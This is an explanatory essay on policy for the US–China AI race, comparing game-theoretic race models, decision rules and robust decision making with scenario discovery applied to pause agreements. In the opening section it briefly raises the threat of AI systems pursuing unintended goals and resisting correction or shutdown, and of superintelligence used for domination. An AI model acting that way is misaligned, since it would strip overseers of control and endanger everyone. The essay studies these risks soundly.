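# AI competition policies that hold up across different kinds of race

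## What does it mean for an AI policy to hold up across different races?

### The competition in outline

The race to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems is mainly between the United States and China. Private companies do most of the building, led in the United States by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The American private sector also far outspends the government. Private AI investment in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. "The United States" therefore refers to several parties that do not always act together. For example, after a dispute over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply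 chain risk while US operations in Iran still relied on its model.

The United States is ahead by most measures. According to Segal, it had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15%. These chips and the data centers and electricity behind them are together called compute. The research group Epoch AI scores models on a single index of capability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through early 2026, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

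Opinions differ on what the prize is. Many in Washington think it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and beyond it superintelligence, which would do them far better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the belief that whichever country gets there first could dominate the rest. President Trump's version of this belief is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other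 lines, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

People fear several outcomes from an AI race. A rival who reaches superintelligence first might use it to dominate everyone else, although the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could easily cancel out a nuclear deterrent. War could start before anyone reaches superintelligence, because military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a country that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to strike while it can. Humans could also lose control of AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and resist correction or shutdown, in which case it would hardly matter which country built them.

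Meanwhile, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same remarks, he insisted that American labs must keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An observer could read that week as the start of cooperation or as a more polite form of competition.

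### Deep uncertainty

Every proposal for handling AI competition depends on assumptions about the race. Limits on chip exports make the most sense if a lead in compute lasts. A slowdown by one country makes sense if that country has months to spare, and a treaty makes sense if each side can catch the other cheating. A *race structure* is a set of these assumptions, covering who competes, what winning brings, what rivals know and who suffers if things go wrong.

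Experts disagree about the structure of AI competition, and their disagreement fits what policy analysts call *deep uncertainty*. RAND's short guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term when people do not know or cannot agree on which model describes the situation, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three seem to be true of AI competition.

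Models of AI races give different results depending on inputs that nobody can measure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed of development, from a full stop to a full race. At an intermediate risk of disaster, both racing and pacing (deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could) are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by switching alone. At a high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The results of a RAND model of two economies competing over AGI depend on a different unknown, whether an early lead fades or becomes so entrenched that the rival can no longer compete. A government that misjudges this will either overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate a lasting one.

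The probabilities are also uncertain. AI researchers disagreed in a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, with 40% seeing at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. People's values differ too. Someone who fears domination by a rival more than an uncontrollable AI will rank the same outcomes differently from someone who fears the AI more, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

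The competitors face this uncertainty too, and it can change what they do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest jointly to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they were unsure where the threshold lay or what crossing it would do, joint investment collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate.

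### Why one favored model is fragile

The usual way to choose a policy is to settle on the likeliest future, model it, and pick whatever does best in the model. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, grants that this works for many problems but argues that it breaks down when there are many options, the system is complex, and the probabilities are hard to state, which is when governments most want help. A detailed model can also give planners an unwarranted sense of control, so that a surprise does more harm. Mengesha sees two ways the method can fail in AI policy. The parties may never agree on the assumptions and so decide nothing, or they may agree, plan with confidence, and then face a future different from the one they planned for.

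*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), for example, models an AI race in which a leading country advances from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month carries some chance of catastrophe, which depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving. Safety research lowers that chance. A follower starts six months behind and learns from both the leader and its own research.

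Gan tries out several rules that the leader might impose on its own labs. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger below a limit. An "R&D-model lag" makes researchers work with the AI of some fixed number of months earlier. These are the chances of catastrophe, with a full-speed race for comparison:

| Policy of the leader | No rival in the model | Rival races; danger ends when the first country finishes | Rival races; danger lasts until both finish |
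|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 68% | 87% | 97% |

An analyst who left the rival out would recommend the ceiling. But if a rival is racing and the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of AI, the ceiling is the worst of the three policies and full speed is the best. The ceiling and the lag both slow the leader late in the process, when capability and monthly risk are high, and the unrestrained follower catches up during those months. Two highly dangerous AI programs then run at the same time. The last two columns differ only in their *closure rule*, the assumption about whether the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level or only when each country has reached it. In the second case, the lag is best, but by only two points.

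Gan offers these numbers as a scenario and says they do not prove a universal ranking. The percentages deserve little weight on their own, but the reversal is harder to dismiss because it comes from an ordinary situation in which a follower keeps going while the leader slows down near the most dangerous part of the path.

### Policies in rows, races in columns

In the table above, each row is a policy, each column is a race structure, and each cell gives the policy's result if the race has that structure. Reading down a column shows which policy is best for a single race, while reading along a row shows what happens to a policy if its supporters were wrong about the race.

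A *robust policy* works acceptably under many race structures, though it may not be the best under any of them. A *structure-dependent policy* loses its benefit or becomes harmful when the race structure changes, as the risk ceiling does once a rival appears.

Popper defines robustness a little differently, as performing well compared with the alternatives over a wide variety of plausible futures. He adds that when a robust plan fails, the consequences are likely to be less dire than when a plan built for one set of circumstances fails. Comparing the alternatives is useful, but as he notes, the best available option may still be bad. In the last column of the table, the lag beats both other policies but still leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe. So whether a policy performs "acceptably" has to be judged against some standard outside the table as well as against the other rows.

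### Three rules for choosing a row

Usually no single policy does best in every kind of race, and the choice then depends on a decision rule. Suppose a government must choose between offering a treaty and starting a crash program, and does not know whether its rival keeps agreements. The scores for this example are invented and run from 0 (disaster) to 100 (as good as one could hope).

| Policy | Rival keeps agreements | Rival cheats |
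|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 90 | 30 |
| Crash program | 50 | 40 |

*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the crash program, because its worst score is 40 and the treaty's is 30.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given race is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that race. The treaty is the minimax regret choice because its regret is never more than 10 points, while the crash program's can reach 40.

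*Satisficing* means setting a threshold for acceptable outcomes and choosing the policy that meets it in as many races as possible. A government with a threshold of 35 would choose the crash program, which meets it in both columns.

If that threshold rises to 60, satisficing favors the treaty, the only policy that ever reaches it. Two officials could agree on every number in the table and still recommend different policies, because one won't risk a score of 30 and the other won't give up the chance of a 90.

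### Best on average, harmless, or acceptable

People who call a policy robust may mean that it is best on average, that it never does harm, or that it is acceptable almost everywhere. A policy can do no harm and still leave the risk unacceptably high in some races. Under another of Gan's policies, the leader pauses capability research for 12 months and moves the freed compute into safety research. With a rival racing, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% at full speed to 29% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but only from 99% to 94% if it lasts until both finish.

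If those two races get equal weight, the pause averages 61.5%, the lowest of the ten policies in Gan's comparison. But if the race in which danger ends at the first finish gets less than about 40% of the weight, a different policy has the lowest average. That policy holds capability research to 0.85% of compute throughout, gives 25% to safety research, and comes out at 67% in both races. Anyone who calls a policy "best on average" is assuming how likely each race is, and under deep uncertainty that is part of what people disagree about.

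The pause also does no harm in either race, in the sense that the risk is lower than at full speed. This is a weak standard, because a policy with almost no effect would also meet it, and it doesn't measure how much risk remains.

Whether the pause is acceptable in almost every race depends on the risk threshold, but it is hard to imagine one that would allow a 94% chance of catastrophe. So a policy can have the best average, do no harm in any column, and still fail in half of them. Even a policy that passes in nine races out of ten could be reckless, depending on what happens in the tenth.

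A policy may also look robust only because the analyst tried too few races, and no decision rule removes this problem. Adding another race can only worsen a policy's worst result or leave it unchanged. The 12-month pause ranks first of Gan's ten policies when the danger ends at the first finish but fifth when it does not, and an analyst who tested only the first case would not have seen the drop.

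Missing columns can also make a policy look worse than it is. The follower in Gan's comparison keeps to a fixed program whatever the leader does, so none of the columns contains a rival who slows down in response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, and a column built on that idea would probably make a pause by one side look better. An analyst can also inflate a policy's pass rate by adding similar columns. Nine slight variations on a race that suits the policy, plus one race that does not, yield a pass rate of 90%, which reflects the analyst's choice of columns more than the policy's merits.

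## What kinds of AI race are plausible?

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

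Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that a team that cuts safety to win encourages its competitors to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of each other can each increase the danger.

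Later modelers kept the trade-off between safety and speed but changed other assumptions. These are the ones that matter most for the results:

| Assumption | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | The most capable racer wins, however small its lead | A small lead barely changes the odds |
| Prize | The winner takes everything | The loser keeps a good share |
| Racers and gap | Two equals | A leader and a laggard, or many racers |
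| Who suffers from a disaster | Everyone | Only the careless racer |
| Payoffs | Racing pays whatever the rival does | Racing pays only if the rival races |
| Sabotage | Racers can only go faster | Racers can also damage each other's programs |
| Closure rule | The danger ends when the first racer finishes | The danger lasts until each has finished |

### Decisiveness, the prize and the gap

*Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so decisiveness is total. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes decisiveness depend on a measure of technological uncertainty. In its formulas, a lead that gives the front-runner a 73% chance of winning gives only a 62% chance when that uncertainty doubles.

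Two states in this model each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. With equal racers, low uncertainty and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the formulas give these results:

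- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The gap between the states can matter as much as the cost. At a cost of 2, equal racers could settle on a mutual pause. But if the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard then sprints, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion." A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, equal racers can sustain one at a cost of about 0.8.

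Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, and that governments may be closer to this point than people assume. The first conclusion follows from their model, but the evidence for the second consists largely of open letters, American opinion polls and safety summits. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh disaster against defeat. It is also unclear whether to model the United States and China as near-equals or as a leader and a laggard, since an average lead of seven months could fit either description, depending on how much advantage a month gives.

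Adding firms to a race does not always make it more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance and cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees when another stops, no firm goes beyond a certain level of technology, however many firms there are. The last firm still running would want to stop at that level. The second-to-last firm knows this and can safely stop there too, and the same reasoning applies to each firm before it. The result requires every firm to trust all the others to reason this way, which is less plausible with ten firms than with two.

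### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say that nobody can afford to slow down usually have a *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In this game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Gan gives an example with two countries that face the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each, and control over the outcome is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

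| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both countries race and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

Now keep Gan's formulas but suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% whenever anyone races, whether one country or both. The result is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone:

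| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Race | 1.7 | 0.7 |

In a stag hunt, a country races only if it expects its rival to race. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, but both countries prefer mutual pausing. With the other inputs unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk from racing is below 34% and a stag hunt if it is between 34% and 70%. Above 70%, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

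Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but reject the assumptions behind it. They think that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare global AI competition to a stag hunt, because one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it, and both gain by preventing mistakes. The comparison is convincing for commercial AI, but less so for a government that expects superintelligence to let one country dominate the rest, since two rivals cannot both have that control.

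Some company leaders describe their position as a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't commit either company to a pause, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

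### Does greater danger restrain the racers?

When only the developer that skips safety procedures would suffer the consequences, a greater danger gives it more reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this kind of race, in which skipping the procedures lets a developer move faster. The model fits a company that would lose customers if its product were faulty. Losing control of a superintelligence, by contrast, would hurt everyone, and modelers disagree about whether a shared danger makes developers more careful.

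In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed speed and determines how much capability the world can handle. Danger arises only when the more capable firm exceeds this limit, and it grows as the firm moves further above it. The leading firm can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down. Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

The results depend on where the disaster rate falls relative to two cutoffs. Below the lower one, two firms that slow down together lose more in growth than they gain in safety, so only racing is an equilibrium. Above the upper one, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit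 of time. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that never slows earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced.

In this model, even very high danger does not guarantee restraint. If capability is already far above what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two countries compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *p*. If it goes wrong, each country suffers a loss of *D*. The payoffs are:

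- Deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Following: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country deploys whenever *pV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. But deployment is worthwhile only when *pV* exceeds *I* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region," because countries in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

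For example, let *p* be one half, *I* be 1 and *D* be 10. A country deploys once the prize reaches 2, although the gamble is worth taking only at 12. If *D* rises to 100, the gamble is worth taking only at 102, but the country still deploys at 2. In this example, greater danger makes more of the deployments bad bets but doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

Danger does speed up the race if a country believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives itself a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival a 45% chance. With *D* at 10, it now deploys when the prize reaches 1 instead of 2. The more it fears a disaster (a larger *D*), the smaller the prize that would lead it to deploy.

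The two models differ mainly in what happens when a racer holds back. In Tan's payoffs, a country that does not deploy becomes the follower of a country that does, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, and there is no outcome in which both wait. Time spent on safety research raises *p* in this model, but the comparison between leading and following omits what both countries would gain from that time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader that slows down lowers the danger, and its rival may slow down in response.

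In Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons, a country that refrains from a first strike survives, so its payoff from waiting is 0 instead of −(1 − *p*)*D*. That change alone means the catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan defends the assumption by saying that the AGI race is already under way, so a rival will accelerate by default and no one can deter it. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players instead choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

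The size of the prize for second place matters too. If the follower in the example above received 40% of the prize, the point at which a country deploys would rise from 2 to 10.

Fudenberg and Koh examine some of the cases between these positions by varying how much firms trust each other. In this version of their model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and firms learn of a stop only after a delay. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Tan's result therefore seems right for countries that are certain their rivals will not stop, but too strong as a general claim about shared danger. We cannot learn whether the United States and China are that certain about each other by making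 the catastrophe in a model larger.

### How people play a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people respond to a rival. In the experiment, 338 people played companies in two-player online races. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

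A winning or tied player could then lose all its earnings from the race. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand through a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

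The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 choices was that players responded to their rivals. If the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%. There is weaker evidence that race position also mattered. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead appears to have the opposite effect.

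The authors found these patterns by searching the data after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The risk was also private, so the experiment cannot show whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains racers. But many players seem to have adjusted to what the other had just done, which makes it harder to assume that a rival will press on regardless. Governments may behave differently from people playing for small sums.

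AI models also cannot simply stand in for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used the same kind of race with frontier language models and found that they followed extreme policies, while people's play was more varied.

### Sabotage

In the models so far, the racers can only speed up or slow down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets the United States and China interfere with each other, and models the race through a series of games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries would grow most if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

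Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition can also support cooperation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if anyone exceeds it. The last game adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation, in the form of limits on proliferation, only in this last game.

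Strategists also disagree about whether the ability to sabotage a rival would be stabilizing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reviews some proposals that rely on the threat of destroying a rival's data centers to keep both countries to an agreement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A threat of sabotage could deter a country from cheating, but it could also persuade a country that suspects cheating to strike before it is sure.

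### A leader, a follower and growing compute

Many race models stop when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model, because a losing country might still build a superintelligence and lose control of it. In Gan's model, this can happen under one of the two closure rules.

Capability in this model runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1 at the final level. Quadrupling the leader's research compute doubles its speed. More capable AI also speeds up research, which goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom for the same compute. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader uses half of it for capability research and 5% for safety research, and takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and 18 months to reach 1.

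At full speed, half the danger comes from using capable AI and half from training stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The rest of its progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods to those behind, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows. So if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, although it starts only six months behind. The follower also gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader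 does at full speed.

The danger ends when the first competitor finishes only if the winner also ends the danger from its rival's program, perhaps through some defensive intervention. Gan explicitly presents this as an assumption, not a result.

The main inputs are judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe for a full-speed leader without a rival, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81% is calculated from the model's other inputs, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version of the calculation, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range, also considers a lower value of 25%, and repeats the main results for a leader that takes 36 months to finish.

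## How can a policy be tested against many races at once?

If most inputs to a race model are guesses, an analyst can run a policy through thousands of combinations of guesses and look for the ones in which it fails. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a procedure for doing this, called *robust decision making*, for decisions under deep uncertainty. The procedure relies on computers partly because people cannot keep track of enough at once. Gan's race model has more than a dozen inputs, but research by Gary Klein, cited in the book, found that people's mental simulations usually contain no more than three key variables and six steps.

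### The steps of robust decision making

1. State the goals. The parties to the decision say which outcomes they care about, and they need not all care about the same ones.
2. List the policies, including any that people are already arguing for.
3. Run each policy through a model under many combinations of assumptions. Lempert and colleagues suggest anywhere from hundreds to millions.
4. Find the combinations in which a policy misses the goals.
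5. Revise the policy to deal with those failures, and run it again.
6. Compare what each surviving policy gives up.

Lempert and colleagues label the parts of the analysis with four letters. X is for uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, L for policy levers, R for the relationships that connect actions to outcomes, and M for the measures used to rank outcomes. In Gan's race, X would include the follower's lag and compute, L would include pauses and limits on research, R would be the equations for progress and danger, and M would be the chance of catastrophe. A race structure is one combination of X and R.

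In the fourth step, someone proposes that a policy always performs well, and the computer searches for a plausible future in which it does not. If a wide search finds none, the case for the policy is stronger.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They used a simple model called Wonderland and ranked the results by four sets of values. No fixed near-term policy was robust. They then tried policies that set an environmental target for the next ten years and adjust the effort each year to reach it. They settled on a version that pursues the target only within a cost limit. A group of RAND colleagues, standing in for the public, then imagined surprises that would break with current trends, and the team tested the policy against those too. The policy still did badly in a few futures, which the team described as a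 bet that a decision-maker would knowingly take.

The demonstration was explicitly not meant to recommend an environmental policy. The more useful lesson for AI is that the policy became robust by changing in response to events. A leader in an AI race could likewise pause and plan to restart once the follower comes within a set number of months. But the leader would have to see the follower's progress, which a rival has good reason to hide, and might see it too late to respond.

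### Scenario discovery

It is hard to learn much from a list of several hundred failed runs, so *scenario discovery* searches the runs for simple conditions under which a policy fails. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced the method in 2010, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their original data.

The analyst first labels each run a pass or a failure, using a pass mark that somebody has to choose. An algorithm then looks for a "box" that contains mostly failures. A box is a set of ranges for some of the inputs, such as "the follower is less than eight months behind and has more than half the leader's compute." With two inputs, it is a rectangle on a graph.

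The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), from Friedman and Fisher's *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999). PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. At each step, it removes a thin slice, say 5% of the runs, from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe a step called pasting, in which PRIM adds thin slices back to the box. To find a second box, PRIM sets aside the runs in the first one and starts over with the rest.

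"Patient" refers to how thin the slices are. Friedman and Fisher contrast their approach with the "greedy" one used by most rule-finding algorithms, which make large cuts early. Removing 5% of the remaining runs at a time, PRIM needs about 30 peels to get from 1,000 runs to 210. An algorithm that halved the box each time would drop below 210 on its third cut, and a bad first cut would discard 500 runs.

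Two numbers measure how good a box is. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and PRIM finds a box of 210 runs that contains 170 of the failures.

- *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Here it is 170 out of 200, or 85%.
- *Density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Here it is 170 out of 210, or 81%.

This box leaves out 30 failures and includes 40 runs in which the policy was fine. It is still informative because only 20% of all runs fail.

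Coverage usually falls as density rises. As PRIM peels, it produces a series of boxes, from the full set (100% coverage but only 20% density) to small boxes where nearly every run fails but most of the failures lie outside. The analyst picks one. If a failure means catastrophe, missing one is probably worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to accept a larger box with lower density.

Simplicity also matters, because an official has to remember the result. The sample box in OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy planners, has 85% coverage and restricts only two variables, the gas price and the cost of solar power.

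PRIM can also miss a pattern because it works by hill climbing, taking whichever step looks best at the moment, and can get stuck (Kwakkel and Cunningham 2016, *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*). Suppose a policy fails when two inputs are both high or both low, and passes otherwise. Trimming either end of either input leaves the share of failures about the same, so PRIM has no good first step, even though there are two boxes that contain only failures. A partial check on any box is to apply PRIM to a fresh set of runs and see whether it finds the box again.

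### When could a pause agreement start?

Gan examines an agreement between a leader and a follower to pause capability research. The failure region is simple enough to draw. In the main example, the agreement can start only if a follower that secretly resumed research would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, because the leader needs time to detect the breach and respond.

Suppose there is no diffusion, so the follower advances only through its own research. Let *L* be its lag in months of full-speed progress and *c* its compute as a fraction of the leader's. Gan's formula for the start of the pause then becomes:

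Catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−*L*/12)) / √*c*]

The formula has a square root because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. It has 12s because research capacity doubles every 12 months as compute grows. For a follower six months behind with half the leader's compute, the formula gives exactly six months. It should, because compute doubles every six months, so the follower has what the leader had six months ago. Six months is less than 6.89, so this agreement cannot start.

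Setting the catch-up time to 6.89 months gives the smallest lag that would be enough:

| Follower's compute | Smallest lag at which an agreement can start |
|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 11.6 months |
| Half the leader's | 7.3 months |
| A quarter of the leader's | 4.9 months |

The agreement fails whenever the follower's lag is shorter than a threshold that rises with the follower's compute. The threshold is 4.9 months when the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months when it has half, and 11.6 months when the two have equal compute.

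A box has straight sides, so it can only approximate this region. Suppose an analyst spreads runs evenly over lags from zero to 24 months and over compute from a quarter of the leader's to all of it. By Gan's formula, the agreement fails in 35% of them. Three simple boxes, each with a condition on the lag alone, would do this well:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Lag below 4.9 months | 58% | 100% |
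| Lag below 7.3 months | 83% | 95% |
| Lag below 11.6 months | 100% | 72% |

The middle box's errors follow a pattern. All the failures it misses involve a follower with more than half the leader's compute. For example, a follower ten months behind with as much compute as the leader lies outside the box, but the agreement fails because that follower would have to be 11.6 months behind. An official who remembered only that "seven and a half months is enough" would therefore be wrong about near-equal rivals. The false alarms involve followers with less compute. A follower six months behind with 30% of the leader's compute lies inside the box, but an agreement with it could start, because a lag of 5.4 months would be enough.

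PRIM could add a second box for lags between 7.3 and 9.5 months where the follower has at least three quarters of the leader's compute. This would raise coverage to 91% and leave density at 95%. More boxes would follow the curve more closely, but they would be too hard to remember.

A better solution here is to replace lag and compute with catch-up time. Lag and compute affect the result only through the ratio in Gan's formula, so a single threshold for catch-up time separates every failure from every pass. In a larger model, the analyst usually does not know in advance which combination of inputs to use. Statistical methods can search for one, but a weighted sum of six inputs may mean little to the person making the decision.

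The two-input graph also leaves out diffusion, which can change whether an agreement can start. With diffusion, Gan's follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag, so an agreement can start. If the same follower kept pace through its own research alone, it would need only six months, so an agreement could not start. The 7.3-month rule would wrongly reject the main case.

The United States and China can be placed only loosely on the graph. Gan's lag applies to a later stage, when AI already automates machine learning engineering, and the 6.89 months come from values and monitoring costs that Gan chose as an illustration. In Segal's figures, China had about a fifth of the American compute. At that ratio, the formula would require a lag of about 4.3 months, close to the shortest gap that Epoch AI found between the two countries' models.

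#### Revising the policy

Once an analyst knows where a policy fails, the next step is to change the policy. Suppose the two countries halve the cost of monitoring. The catch-up time that the agreement needs falls from 6.89 months to 3.45, and the whole curve drops. The smallest sufficient lag becomes 4.3 months for a follower with the leader's compute, 2.9 with half and 2.0 with a quarter. In the same set of runs, the share of failures falls from 35% to 14%. In the remaining failures, the follower is very close behind.

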